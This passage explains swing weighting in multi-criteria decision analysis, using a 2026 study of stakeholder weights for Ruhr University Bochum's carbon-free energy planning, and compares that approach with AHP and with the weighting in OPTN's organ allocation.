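*Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (Bergup, Finke and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which 11 stakeholders from different institutional groups gave their weights for planning a carbon-free energy supply for Ruhr University Bochum in Germany. The university uses about as much energy as 12,000 households. The study used the swing method, which the UK government's guidance on scoring options recommends.

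Suppose the options cost from €10 million to €16 million a year, emit from 0 to 6,000 tonnes, and cause low to high disruption to the campus. The person imagines an option that is worst on every criterion and chooses the criterion they would most like to move to its best value. If they pick emissions, that swing gets 100 points. They might then give the cost swing 60 and the disruption swing 40, which makes the weights 50% for emissions, 30% for cost and 20% for disruption. Like other stated weights, the 60 holds only for this range of costs, and people tend to adjust it too little when the range changes.

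Swing weighting requires one number per criterion, so eight criteria need eight numbers, compared with 28 pairwise comparisons in AHP. The extra comparisons make it possible to calculate AHP's consistency ratio. Swing weighting has no such built-in check, so an interviewer has to notice contradictions.

Stakeholders in the Bochum interviews also named the objectives themselves, whereas OPTN's participants could weigh only the goals that its committee had chosen. The Bochum objectives guided a computer model that produced 691 possible energy systems with nearly optimal costs. Bergup and colleagues then ranked the systems by the stakeholders' preferences to see where people agreed and where they conflicted, while the answers of OPTN's participants were averaged. A planner with one campus and 11 stakeholders can keep each person's ranking, but a network that has to put every lung patient in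 the country into a single order must combine people's preferences at some point.

Bergup and colleagues also had an easier task in one respect, because their interviews had to narrow down a set of plans, and someone could still reject a plan that scored well but looked wrong. OPTN's score ranks patients as soon as a donor appears, so a mistaken weight affects people before a committee can review it. The interviews show that 11 people can supply usable weights directly. But as in the lung and kidney exercises, no second group answered the same question by another method, so it is unknown whether choices between energy systems would have given different weights.
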